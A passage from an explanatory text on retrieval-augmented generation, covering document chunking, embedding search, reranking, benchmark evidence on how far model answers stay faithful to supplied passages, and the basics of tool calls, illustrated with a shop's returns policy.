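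| Search | The question | A list of candidate passages |
| Reranking | The question and the candidates | The best few passages, in order |
| Prompt assembly | Those passages, the system prompt and the conversation | The text that the model continues |

### Preparing the documents

Lewis and colleagues split each article in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into separate 100-word passages, 21 million in total. Choosing a length is a compromise, because a long passage includes irrelevant text and a short one may lack the context needed to understand it. For example, if the cut falls just below the heading "Opened headphones" in the shop's policy, the next passage contains "30 days" but not what it applies to.

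*Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes two common remedies: letting neighbouring passages overlap, and searching short passages but giving the model a longer one that contains the match. Overlap may not be worth the expense. In *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, Bennani (2026) found that it made the index more expensive without measurable benefit, and that splitting at sentence boundaries was the most cost-effective approach. Those tests used one search method and one small language model, so an operator should check the result on its own documents. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes an easy check of this kind, recording whether each known answer is still present in the passages after splitting.

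Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Training arranges these vectors so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The small pipeline in *A Systems-Level Analysis* uses 384 numbers per passage, and larger embedding models use several thousand. The usual measure of closeness between a question vector q and a passage vector d is cosine similarity,

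$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With only two numbers per vector, a question about returns might be (0.8, 0.6), the returns policy (0.6, 0.8) and a page on delivery charges (−0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the similarity is just the sum of the products. It is 0.96 for the policy and 0 for the delivery page.

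Comparing a question with 21 million vectors one at a time would be slow, so Lewis and colleagues used an approximate index, which examines only a small part of the collection and may occasionally miss the closest match. A shop with a few hundred passages can compare the question with all of them. When the policy changes, the shop replaces the passage and its vector without changing the language model. Lewis and colleagues showed that swapping the index in this way updates a system's answers.

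### From the customer's message to the prompt

A customer's latest message is often a poor search query. For example, "And if I've opened them?" mentions neither headphones nor returns. A language model can use the earlier messages to rewrite this as "Can I return opened headphones 40 days after buying them?" In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) found that searching on the last turn alone gave much worse results on every metric than searching on the whole conversation.

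The embedding model then turns the question into a vector, and the index returns the k nearest passages. Keyword search instead ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and its standard scoring formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight. Keyword search is good at finding an exact product code but can miss a passage that says "earphones" when the customer wrote "headphones". Hybrid systems run both searches and merge the results.

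Recall at k measures how much of the relevant material the search finds. If G is the set of passages that the question requires and Sₖ is the set of the top k results, then

$$\text{recall@}k=\frac{|S_k\cap G|}{|G|}$$

averaged over many test questions. Suppose an answer needs the passage on time limits and another on the condition of the box. If only one of them is in the top ten, recall at 10 is 0.5 for that question. Raising k can't lower recall, but it fills the prompt with more irrelevant text.

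A reranker can then sort the candidates more carefully. The embedding model computes vectors for the question and the passage separately, whereas a reranker processes the two texts together and can match their details. Shuster and colleagues note that this gives the best results but takes far too much computation to run on millions of passages, so systems use it only on a short list. A reranker cannot recover a passage that the search missed. Its benefit also varies. In *A Systems-Level Analysis*, reranking had little measurable effect, perhaps because the reranker relied on much the same signal as the search.

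Finally, software assembles the prompt from the system prompt, the selected passages and the conversation. Bousetouane (2026) points out in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* that someone also has to decide which sources have authority, which are stale, and how to keep retrieved text separate from the operator's instructions.

### The original formula and present practice

Lewis and colleagues' system generated an answer from each passage separately and then combined the results. For a question x, an answer y and passages z,

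$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k}p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z),\qquad p(z\mid x)\propto \exp\big(d(z)\cdot q(x)\big)$$

The first factor in each term of the sum is the passage's weight, which grows with the similarity between the passage's vector d(z) and the question's vector q(x). The second is the probability that the model gives the answer when that is the only passage it has.

Suppose the customer asks whether he can still return his opened headphones after 40 days, and the search finds two passages. The 30-day policy has a weight of 0.6, and a passage that lets customers return faulty goods for a year has a weight of 0.4. With the policy, the model answers "no" with a probability of 0.95. With the passage on faulty goods, that probability is only 0.30. The combined probability of "no" is

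$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.30=0.57+0.12=0.69$$

Better search would help directly. If the weights were 0.9 and 0.1, the probability of "no" would be 0.885.

Because the passage weights are part of the formula, ordinary pairs of questions and answers can train the search as well as the model. Training raises the weight of passages that make the right answer more probable. Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the language model together but kept the passage vectors fixed so they would not have to rebuild the index. They also tried a version that recalculates the mixture at every token, so one answer can draw on several passages.

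Current systems usually put all the passages into one prompt and generate a single answer, often with a general-purpose chat model that was not trained jointly with the search. The similarity scores then determine only which passages are included and in what order. Putting the passages together lets the model combine facts from them. With both of the shop's passages in its context, it could take into account that the customer has reported no fault, and give "no" a probability well above 0.69. However, this method has no explicit weights, so the operator has no figure for how much each passage contributed.

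### How much retrieval helps

On Natural Questions, a set of real questions from Google users, Lewis and colleagues' system gave the exact expected answer 44.5% of the time. The best model without retrieval scored 36.6%, although it had 11 billion parameters and their answer generator had 400 million. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, their system was still correct 11.8% of the time. It could still use knowledge stored in the model's parameters, which helps accuracy but allows answers that the retrieved passages don't support.

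Shuster and colleagues applied the method to conversation. They fine-tuned the same 400-million-parameter model with and without retrieval from Wikipedia, and researchers in their laboratory rated 100 responses from each version on topics absent from the training conversations. Without retrieval, 68.2% of responses contained something factually incorrect, compared with 7.9% for the best retrieval system. The share containing some correct knowledge rose from 34.1% to 96.1%. Giving that system 25 passages instead of 5 raised the share of responses with factual errors to 19.8%. The raters also found its responses somewhat less engaging than those of the model without retrieval.

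Those models are tiny by current standards, but the benefit has not disappeared. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 1,000 short factual questions, three times each, with and without retrieval. A panel of three models from different companies graded the answers with no indication of which system had produced them.

| GPT-5.4 | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
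|---|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | 28.6% | 55.4% | 16.0% |
| With retrieval | 94.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% |

The conditions favoured retrieval because Do Rosario and colleagues built the collection by finding one web document for each question, and 982 of the 1,000 documents contained the answer. A company's files are rarely so complete. The three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells a competing product, but that product finished behind OpenAI's. The gap between the two rows is also too large for a commercial interest to explain.

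### How the search fails

Nearest-neighbour search returns the k closest passages even if none of them contains the answer. In tests by do Rosario and colleagues, the documents for 18 questions lacked the answer, so a grounded system should have declined all 18. CustomGPT.ai's product answered in 17% of trials, OpenAI's in 22% and Google's in 98%. At least half of each product's answers were correct, and those must have come from the models' weights. The comparison between products is rough, because OpenAI's and Google's were instructed to decline when the documents lacked an answer and CustomGPT.ai's was not.

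An answer may also depend on several passages, and finding some of them is much easier than finding them all. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) used questions that require two to four facts from different news articles. They split 609 articles into 6,296 passages and searched them with a commercial embedding model. The top ten results contained at least one of the required facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. Similarly, if a shop has separate pages on discounts and gifts, a search for "Can I return a discounted pair that I bought as a gift?" may find one rule and miss the exception to it.

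Retrieval can also confuse products with similar names. The manuals for two headphone models, HX-200 and HX-210, may be almost identical, and so may their vectors. Keyword search can help because the codes differ. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that ready-made embedding models have blind spots for particular entities, and cites earlier evidence that false matches accumulate as an index grows. Splitting a manual into passages makes confusion more likely if the product's name appears only in the title. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with questions that identified a research paper by an author's surname or a few words of its title. Putting titles, abstracts and section structure back around the retrieved passages improved the scores of four out of five models, though on only 38 answerable questions.

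Cosine similarity also doesn't account for dates. A question about returns matches the shop's old page with the 14-day limit as closely as it matches the current policy. One of Shuster and colleagues' systems produced the outdated claim that the footballer Thierry Henry managed Monaco, which had been true when they collected their copy of Wikipedia. The shop can prevent such errors by deleting old pages, or by labelling each passage with its dates and filtering by date before the search.

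### What a single vector can represent

Some failures could follow from the geometry of vectors. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many numbers a vector needs if every possible set of k documents, out of n, is to be the top result for some question. They require a margin: the question must score each document in the set at least 2γ above every document outside it, where all vectors have length 1. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

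$$d\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof is a packing argument. Each set of documents needs its own question vector, and the margin requires any two of these vectors to be at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of vectors can be that far apart in a space of d dimensions, so the number of different sets that can be retrieved is also limited.

With γ at 0.1 and a million documents, the bound is 12 dimensions for pairs, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and web-scale search generally uses fewer than 1,000. The bound also understates how many dimensions are needed. When Weller and colleagues optimized the vectors directly, without requiring them to represent language, they needed more than 18 dimensions to cover every pair from 100 documents, compared with a bound of 4. A shop with 1,000 passages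 whose questions each need two of them is still far below the limit.

Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test real embedding models. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that a person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes apples?" Each question has exactly two correct documents, drawn from a pool of 46 that are paired in nearly every possible way. The single-vector models struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results, while BM25, a keyword search method, was almost perfect. But on a version with only the 46 documents, replacing the listed items with synonyms cut BM25's score by more than 89%, compared with 39% for one leading embedding model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a reranker with all 46 original documents in its context, answered every question correctly.

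The theorem does not explain these low scores, because freely adjusted vectors can solve the 46-document version in 12 dimensions, and the models that failed had up to 4,096. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, trace the problem to the step that turns a question into a vector. They kept the stored document vectors fixed and calculated the best possible vector for each question. On most of 20 data sets, including LIMIT, these ideal vectors had a recall of over 95%, while the question vectors that real models produced mostly stayed below 50%. Fine-tuning helped little. One model learned its LIMIT training questions perfectly but reached only 6.8% on new ones.

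The 95% is a generous upper bound, because the vectors are chosen with the correct documents already known. Some of the gap may therefore be impossible to close. Wikum and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. They construct a task, which they acknowledge is contrived, that a small network could solve perfectly but that a broad class of training methods would take exponentially long to learn.

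One way around the problem is to store a vector for every token. For each token of the question, the system finds the highest similarity to any token in a passage, then adds up these values. In Wikum and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned model of this type reached 99.8% on new LIMIT questions. Garg and Shiragur (2026) prove in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some collections, single vectors would have to be exponentially large to rank the relevant documents first, while multiple vectors of moderate size are enough. However, storing multiple vectors makes the index much bigger. Most operators would probably find it simpler to combine vector and keyword search and rerank the results.

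### Fine-tuning and long context as alternatives

An operator could avoid search by training the model on its own documents. This has become affordable, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* describes methods that adjust only 0.1% to 1% as many weights as full fine-tuning, with a small loss of quality. But *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out that knowledge stored in weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. Each change to the returns policy would require another round of training, and the model's answers would still come without a passage to check them against.

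New training can also damage what a model learned before. In *CRMA* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters scored 86% on held-out questions about dogs, then 74% to 78% after further training on other tasks. The paper also compares fine-tuning with retrieval on collections of personal notes. Retrieval was better for looking up facts, which is what most questions to a shop require, and fine-tuning was better for questions that required inference from the notes. This comparison was a small pilot with unequal models.

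The other alternative is to put the whole document collection into the context window every time. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the manuals of three industrial machines, 162 safety questions and two small OpenAI models. A larger model graded the answers against experts' answers.

| Method | Correct | Input tokens per question | Cost per question | Average response time |
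|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three manuals in context | 73.1% | 247,754 | $0.118 | 4.7 s |
| Retrieval by vector | 65.4% | 8,399 | $0.0045 | 5.4 s |

The difference in accuracy was statistically significant, but the difference in speed was not. At 5,000 questions a day, the first method would cost about $590 and the second about $23. The extra 7.7 percentage points of accuracy may be worth the added cost for questions about machine safety, but probably not for questions about headphones.

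Banerjee and colleagues also found an advantage for long context. With the same 11 research papers available to both methods, all five leading models scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher, on a scale of 0 to 1, when given the full papers than with the best retrieval set-up. Retrieval also led the models to decline more of the questions that the papers answered. On the news questions the gap was 26 to 34 percentage points, but the long-context version always received the right articles while retrieval had to find them, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable.

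Retrieving more text does not always help. Bennani's small model gave worse answers once the retrieved text exceeded about 2,500 tokens. Newer models handle far more, but *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reports a 14-point drop in accuracy when the relevant item was in the middle of 500,000 tokens.

That work also tested a combination in which software tries retrieval first and passes only difficult questions to a model with the full text. On LongBench v2, a test with long documents, basic retrieval scored 41.2%, full context 58.4% and the combination 56.9%. The combination sent 18% of questions to the long-context model and cost an average of $0.024 per question, compared with $0.082 for full context. A shop whose policies fill only a few pages can include them in every prompt without using retrieval, since the full text would probably be shorter than the 8,400 tokens that Hamilton and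 colleagues' retrieval system used for each question.

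## How answers depart from the documents supplied

An answer can depart from the shop's returns policy even when the search has found the policy and put it in the context window, because the model's weights also influence each token.

Legal research products that use retrieval can still hallucinate, although some companies that sell them have claimed otherwise. In 2023 Casetext advertised "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters made a similar claim, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested such claims in a preregistered study, one whose plan was fixed before results were collected. LexisNexis' Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 used as a general chatbot. The LexisNexis promise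 covered only citations, and an answer can cite a real case while misstating the court's decision.

These products are closed, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a wrong answer came from a failed search or from a model that departed from good documents. Researchers can separate the two causes by choosing the passages the model receives.

### Passages that lack the answer

A customer asks who pays the postage on a return, and the only passage in the prompt is "We accept opened headphones back within 30 days." The passage is on topic but doesn't mention postage, so the model should reply that the policy doesn't cover it. It may instead reply that the shop refunds the postage, because many shops do.

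*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in them. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages are insufficient. The answer does not have to be true, so the shop's old page with the 14-day limit is sufficient for a question about the time limit. Software can therefore check for sufficiency without knowing the right answer. On 115 questions with passages that people had labelled, Gemini 1.5 Pro classified sufficiency correctly 93% of the time.

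A passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory housed the "room 404" that gave the web error its name. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is highly relevant, but it does not name the laboratory.

Joren and colleagues then compared how models answered with sufficient and insufficient passages, using a small set of difficult questions with human labels.

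| Model | Wrong, sufficient passages | Wrong, insufficient passages | Declined, insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

All four models should have declined to answer far more often when the passages were insufficient. It is less clear whether insufficient passages are worse than none. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without passages and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. But the first figure appears to cover all the questions and the second only those with insufficient passages, and those questions may be harder.

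Joren and colleagues also found that models declined less often when given passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from declining every question to declining 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this drop is expected, since retrieval is meant to help models answer questions they otherwise couldn't. In FreshQA, where Gemini had declined every question, 77.4% of questions came with passages sufficient to answer them. Retrieval can also reduce wrong answers, as it did for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, whose rate of wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2% on one data set and from 63.6% to 59.4% on another.

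### The same question with and without the key fact

A cleaner test keeps the question fixed and changes only the passage. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built 3,344 pairs of passages. One passage in each pair contains the key fact, and the other is the same text with that fact removed, made vague or replaced. For the shop, a pair might be "We accept opened headphones back within 30 days" and "We accept opened headphones back within a limited period." Models were instructed to answer only from the passage, and otherwise to say "I don't know".

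Let y⁺ be the response to the context with the key fact, y⁻ the response to the context without it, and IDK an abstention. The two kinds of error are

$$\text{over-answering}=P(y^-\neq \text{IDK}),\qquad \text{over-abstention}=P(y^+=\text{IDK})$$

A pair counts as fully right only if the model answers correctly when given the fact and abstains when it is missing. Zhang and colleagues tested 39 models and settings, using models with public weights and 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. In 35 of them, over-answering was clearly the more common error. The table shows a selection of the results, averaged over the four parts of the test.

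| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Pairs fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 7.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning off | 27.9% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning on | 56.6% | 2.1% | 33.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 32.4% |

Letting Qwen3.6 write out its reasoning first doubled its over-answering, but reasoning cut over-answering from 32.1% to 17.3% in the smaller Qwen3.5 9B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on problems with checkable answers may be partly responsible, because it often scores an abstention as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues found that benchmarks create the same incentive to answer rather than abstain.

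Some of the unsupported answers were correct because the model had learned the facts in training. In most model families, larger models gave such answers more often. A larger model may therefore seem more helpful while following the operator's documents less closely.

### Teaching or forcing a model to decline

Training can reduce over-answering, but the examples need to be chosen carefully. Zhang and colleagues rewarded small models for answering when the fact was present and for abstaining when it was missing. When the training data included each question both with and without the fact, Llama 3.1 8B's over-answering on questions that require several facts fell from 56.6% to 18.1%, while over-abstention rose from 6.5% to 10.6%. They built the training and test examples in the same way, so the benefit may be smaller on examples built differently.

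In another run, all the answerable training examples required several facts and all the unanswerable ones required a single fact. The model apparently learned to use the type of question to decide whether to answer. It declined 61.7% of the single-fact questions it could have answered from the context and answered 63.4% of the multi-fact questions it should have declined. A shop that trained its assistant on answerable questions about returns and unanswerable questions about repairs might end up with an assistant that declines every question about repairs.

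Joren and colleagues had less success when they fine-tuned Mistral on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in a fifth of them. Even when they made this replacement in examples whose passages were insufficient to answer the question, the model declined only 2.2% of questions on one data set, down from 11.8% before fine-tuning.

Without changing the model, an operator can also check separately whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question. The simplest rule is to decline whenever they are not. Joren and colleagues considered this too blunt, because leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, by drawing on their weights, guessing between two options or filling a small gap. They instead combined the sufficiency check with the model's confidence in its answer, which raised accuracy on the questions it answered by up to about 10%. An operator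 that wants grounded answers may still prefer the simpler rule, since many of the correct answers it blocks have no source.

Software can also respond to a gap by searching again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which one model reads the passages and a draft answer, lists what is missing and requests another search. For the question about postage, it might search for "return shipping costs" before replying. The product answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly, even with three irrelevant document collections mixed in. Google reports gains of up to 34% over standard retrieval, though these are the company's own figures.

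### Passages that contradict what the model learned

Suppose a shop's policy now allows 30 days, but the model saw the old 14-day limit many times in training. The model may still answer "14 days" even with the current policy in its context.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured how often models' answers depart from a document they are given. They wrote 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and asked six models to answer them without any document. They then supplied a document, sometimes after changing the answer in it. The table compares two of the models. In each column, either the model's original answer or the document was right, but not both.

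| Model and its choice | Only the document was right | Only the model's own answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o followed the document | 90.3% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o kept its own answer | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus followed the document | 90.1% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus kept its own answer | 4.2% | 58.5% |

The remaining responses matched neither source. Both models rarely kept a wrong answer when the document was right, but GPT-4o was much more easily misled.

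The models followed a document less often when its figure was far from the one they gave without it. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg; the reference answer was 30 mg. It answered 45 mg when given a document altered to say that, but 20 mg when the altered figure was 300 mg. This tendency could protect a shop that mistyped its returns period as "300 days", but it could also lead a model to misstate the policy of a shop that does allow returns for a year.

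When a model assigned its own answer a probability 10 percentage points higher, it was also 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject. A model probably knows little about a small shop's returns limit, so a document should override its answer about that more easily than its answer about a famous fact.

Recent models still often depart from documents that contradict well-known facts. One part of the test by Zhang and colleagues contains 791 questions, each with two versions of the supporting text, one true and one rewritten to contradict the real world. The prompt again told models to use only the text. Gemma 4 31B gave the answer in the text 85.5% of the time for the true version but only 42.1% for the rewritten one. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 86.4% and 34.5%. Neither model declined more than 14% of the questions with rewritten texts, so about half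 of the responses were answers unsupported by the text. Many of these were presumably the real-world answers the models had learned.

This resistance is much stronger than in *ClashEval*, where models kept their own answer in only about 4% of the cases in which only the document was right. But the models probably had less confidence in those answers, since they were wrong.

### Passages that contradict each other

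If the search returns both the shop's old page and its current policy, the prompt contains two different limits. A model that answers 14 days is faithful to one page and contradicts the other. By Joren and colleagues' definition, these passages are insufficient unless the context also shows which one applies. In their example, "Ali lives in Paris" could mean Paris in France or Paris in Texas, but the country is clear if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. A start date on the current policy could similarly show which limit applies, if the software keeps the date with the passage.

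There is less evidence on how models handle such disagreements. The closest experiment, by Wu, Wu and Zou, added four similar documents to the one that contained the answer. When the main document was wrong and GPT-4o's own answer was right, the model followed the document 38.3% of the time, compared with 58.2% when it received that document alone. The extra documents also lowered accuracy when the main document was correct, from 93.9% to 84.3% for Claude Opus and from 94.1% to 92.2% for GPT-4o.

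Wu, Wu and Zou chose the extra documents for their similarity to the question, not because they contradicted the main one. The results therefore don't show how a model chooses between two clear and incompatible statements. The shop's files may contain several old pages and only one current policy, so it should not rely on repetition to lead the model to the correct limit.

### True statements joined into an unsupported claim

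A model can combine details from the documents supplied into a claim that none of them supports. For example, if a shop's documents state that customers can return opened headphones within 30 days and faulty goods within a year, a model might answer, "You can return opened headphones within a year."

A model can combine passages without making an error. If the limit is 30 days and the customer says he bought the headphones 40 days ago, the model can correctly conclude that he is too late. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, therefore count a step of reasoning as faithful if each claim in it is supported by the supplied texts or follows logically from them. They collected 160,000 step-by-step answers from ten models, had another model describe what went wrong in a sample of them, and sorted the errors into eight categories, four of which are easy to imagine in a shop.

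| Error | What the documents contain | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | The HX-200 has a two-year guarantee and the HX-210 a one-year guarantee | "The HX-210 has a two-year guarantee." |
| Overreaching claim | The shop may refund postage on faulty goods | "We always refund postage on faulty goods." |
| Rule violation | The 30-day limit applies to everything except earbuds | "You can return the earbuds within 30 days." |
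| Evidence neglect | The policy has a 30-day limit | "The policy has no time limit." |

An answer can reach the right conclusion through unsound steps. Pham and colleagues had human annotators label 2,044 steps in 437 answers, which they deliberately chose because automatic judges disagreed on them. Between 29% and 49% of steps were unfaithful, depending on the data set, but these rates are not typical because of how the answers were chosen. Among answers with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right conclusion. A test that checks only the conclusion would pass these answers, though a customer may also act on the faulty explanation.

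### Measuring faithfulness

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), by Google researchers, introduced a single test for all these errors in long answers. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only that document. Judge models fail a response if any informative claim in it lacks support. They also fail a response that avoids errors by being vague, such as a summary that calls wind energy clean but with "some challenges too". The score is the share of responses that pass, averaged over the judges.

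Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, updated the test in December 2025 with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. Kaggle, a Google-owned platform, runs it and keeps some of the prompts private. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1% and GPT-5.1 50.0%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the scores show that an operator can't assume an upgrade will improve grounding. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on this test, although it did far better on questions answered from memory (76.4% against 63.2%), and GPT-5.1 scored well below GPT-5.

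The models used to judge grounding often disagree with people. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. People had rated 252 of the responses as grounded, so a judge that passed every response would have agreed 79% of the time without detecting any ungrounded ones. The researchers therefore chose their judges by a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses.

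The published rates imply the following counts.

| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught, of 68 | Grounded responses wrongly failed, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |

A score of 74% therefore does not mean that 26% of the answers contained an unsupported claim. The test is better suited to comparing models, and only when their scores are far apart.

The other standard measure is the hallucination leaderboard of Vectara, a company that sells search and retrieval software. Models summarise passages, and a classifier scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with its passage. *The Cost of Knowing* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) applied this classifier to summaries of more than 1,000 news passages. On a sample of 100 summaries, the classifier's scores correlated with expert judgements at 0.96.

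Li and colleagues let models review and revise their news summaries, so the resulting scores are not the leaderboard's own results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 0.93, and the much weaker GPT-4o mini scored about 0.91. This narrow range suggests that summarising news no longer distinguishes well between strong and weak models. Scores on the FACTS test ranged more widely, from 29% to 74%.

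Both tests measure faithfulness, not factuality. The judges and the classifier compare the answer only with the supplied text, so an answer that repeated an outdated policy from that text would pass.

### Whether a model should defer to its documents

A model that always follows its documents repeats their errors. If it instead weighs the documents against information from its training, it can correct some of those errors, but the operator then has less control over the answers customers receive.

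Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, measured the cost of deference in 15 systems. For each model they took the set K of questions that it answered correctly without documents. They then edited one statement in the evidence to support a particular wrong answer. The misleading rate is

$$\text{MR}=\frac{\text{questions in }K\text{ where the model gives the planted answer and not the right one}}{\text{all questions in }K}$$

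The model was given either a strict instruction to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken, or a soft one that let it overrule them from its own knowledge. These are the misleading rates on a set of trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the planted answer in the text.

| Model | Strict instruction | Soft instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
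| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 26.0% |
| Search-R1, a model trained to search | 49.6% | 41.3% |

Across the three main data sets, the strict instruction raised the average misleading rate by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points. Under the strict instruction on the trivia questions, models adopted the planted answer 37.0% of the time when it was near the end of the text, 31.4% when it was near the beginning and 30.3% when it was in the middle.

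The strict instruction brought no clear gain in accuracy to offset this. In the trivia test, the seven commercial models averaged about the same accuracy under both instructions when the documents were unaltered. In a separate check of 500 questions with two small models, the strict instruction did not clearly increase the number of wrong answers that correct documents fixed. The soft instruction looks better on accuracy alone.

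The strict instruction told GPT-5.6 to accept the documents even when they seemed wrong, yet it gave the planted answer to only about a fifth of the questions. Some of the other responses were hedged or matched neither option, so the model was not always keeping its own answer. Still, an operator who needs the model to state the shop's policy would want this rate to be close to 100%. The rate may well be higher for a shop's own rules, since the model has no firm belief about them.

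Wu, Wu and Zou used software to compare two answers, one generated with the document and one without, and keep the one in which the model was relatively more confident. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% and cut errors from following a false document by about two thirds, but errors from ignoring a correct document rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. The test contained unusually many false documents, so an operator with accurate documents would gain much less and might lose accuracy overall.

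How strictly a model should follow the supplied documents depends on whether they are more reliable than the model's weights. The shop's current policy determines its return limit, so a strict instruction is the better choice there, provided staff keep the documents correct. There is more reason for scepticism when an assistant searches the open web. In 2024 Google's AI summaries included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had found satirical or mistaken pages.

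The choice is harder for a clinic because its guidelines may be more current than the model's training data but may also contain a dangerous misprint. On English medical exam questions, the strict instruction raised GPT-5.6's misleading rate from 9.8% to 21.4%.

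## Web search, calculators, databases and other tools

A tool is outside software that a model can call, such as a web search, a calculator or a database query. For example, a shop's assistant needs a tool to find out when a customer bought his headphones, because that date is in the order database, not the returns policy.

### How a tool call works

The operator first gives the model each tool's name, purpose and inputs. When a customer asks something, the model can write a structured request, known as a tool call, instead of a reply. The operator's software recognises the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the context window. The model then makes another call or answers, and the loop ends when it answers or reaches a limit on calls.

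Suppose the customer writes on 5 December 2026 to ask whether he can still return his opened headphones. A good run has three calls.

| Tool | What the model writes | What the software adds |
|---|---|---|
| Order database | `find_order("headphones")` | Bought on 26 October 2026 |
| Code | `date(2026,12,5) - date(2026,10,26)` | 40 days |
| Policy search | `search_policy("return opened headphones")` | "We accept opened headphones back within 30 days." |

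The model then replies: "I'm sorry, but you bought these headphones 40 days ago, and we accept opened headphones back only within 30 days."

The tools guarantee only part of this answer. The date is the one in the database, the subtraction is correct for the dates in the code, and the policy sentence is the shop's own wording. Staff can check all three in the software's log. But the model wrote the requests, and if it had entered 26 November as the purchase date, the code would still have run and returned 9 days. The model also wrote the reply as free text, including the "40", the "30" and the conclusion that the customer is too late.

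An operator can guarantee more by moving work from the model into ordinary code. If the software takes the customer's identity from the login, the model can't look up someone else's order. A single tool that returned "too late: 40 days, limit 30" would do both the subtraction and the comparison in code. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, describe a research assistant that extracts data from papers. Its main model receives five sample rows and a reference to the rest, so it can pass on the remaining rows without miscopying them. *MuninAI* also warns that a script can finish without error and still use the wrong variable, formula or unit.

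Tool use in language models developed between 2021 and 2023. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) trained a model to browse the web before answering and rewarded it based on which answers people preferred. ReAct (2022) had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions, so that each result could change its next step. Toolformer (2023), according to Bousetouane's summary, showed that a model can learn when to call a tool, what inputs to give it and how to use the result.

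### How much web search reduces errors

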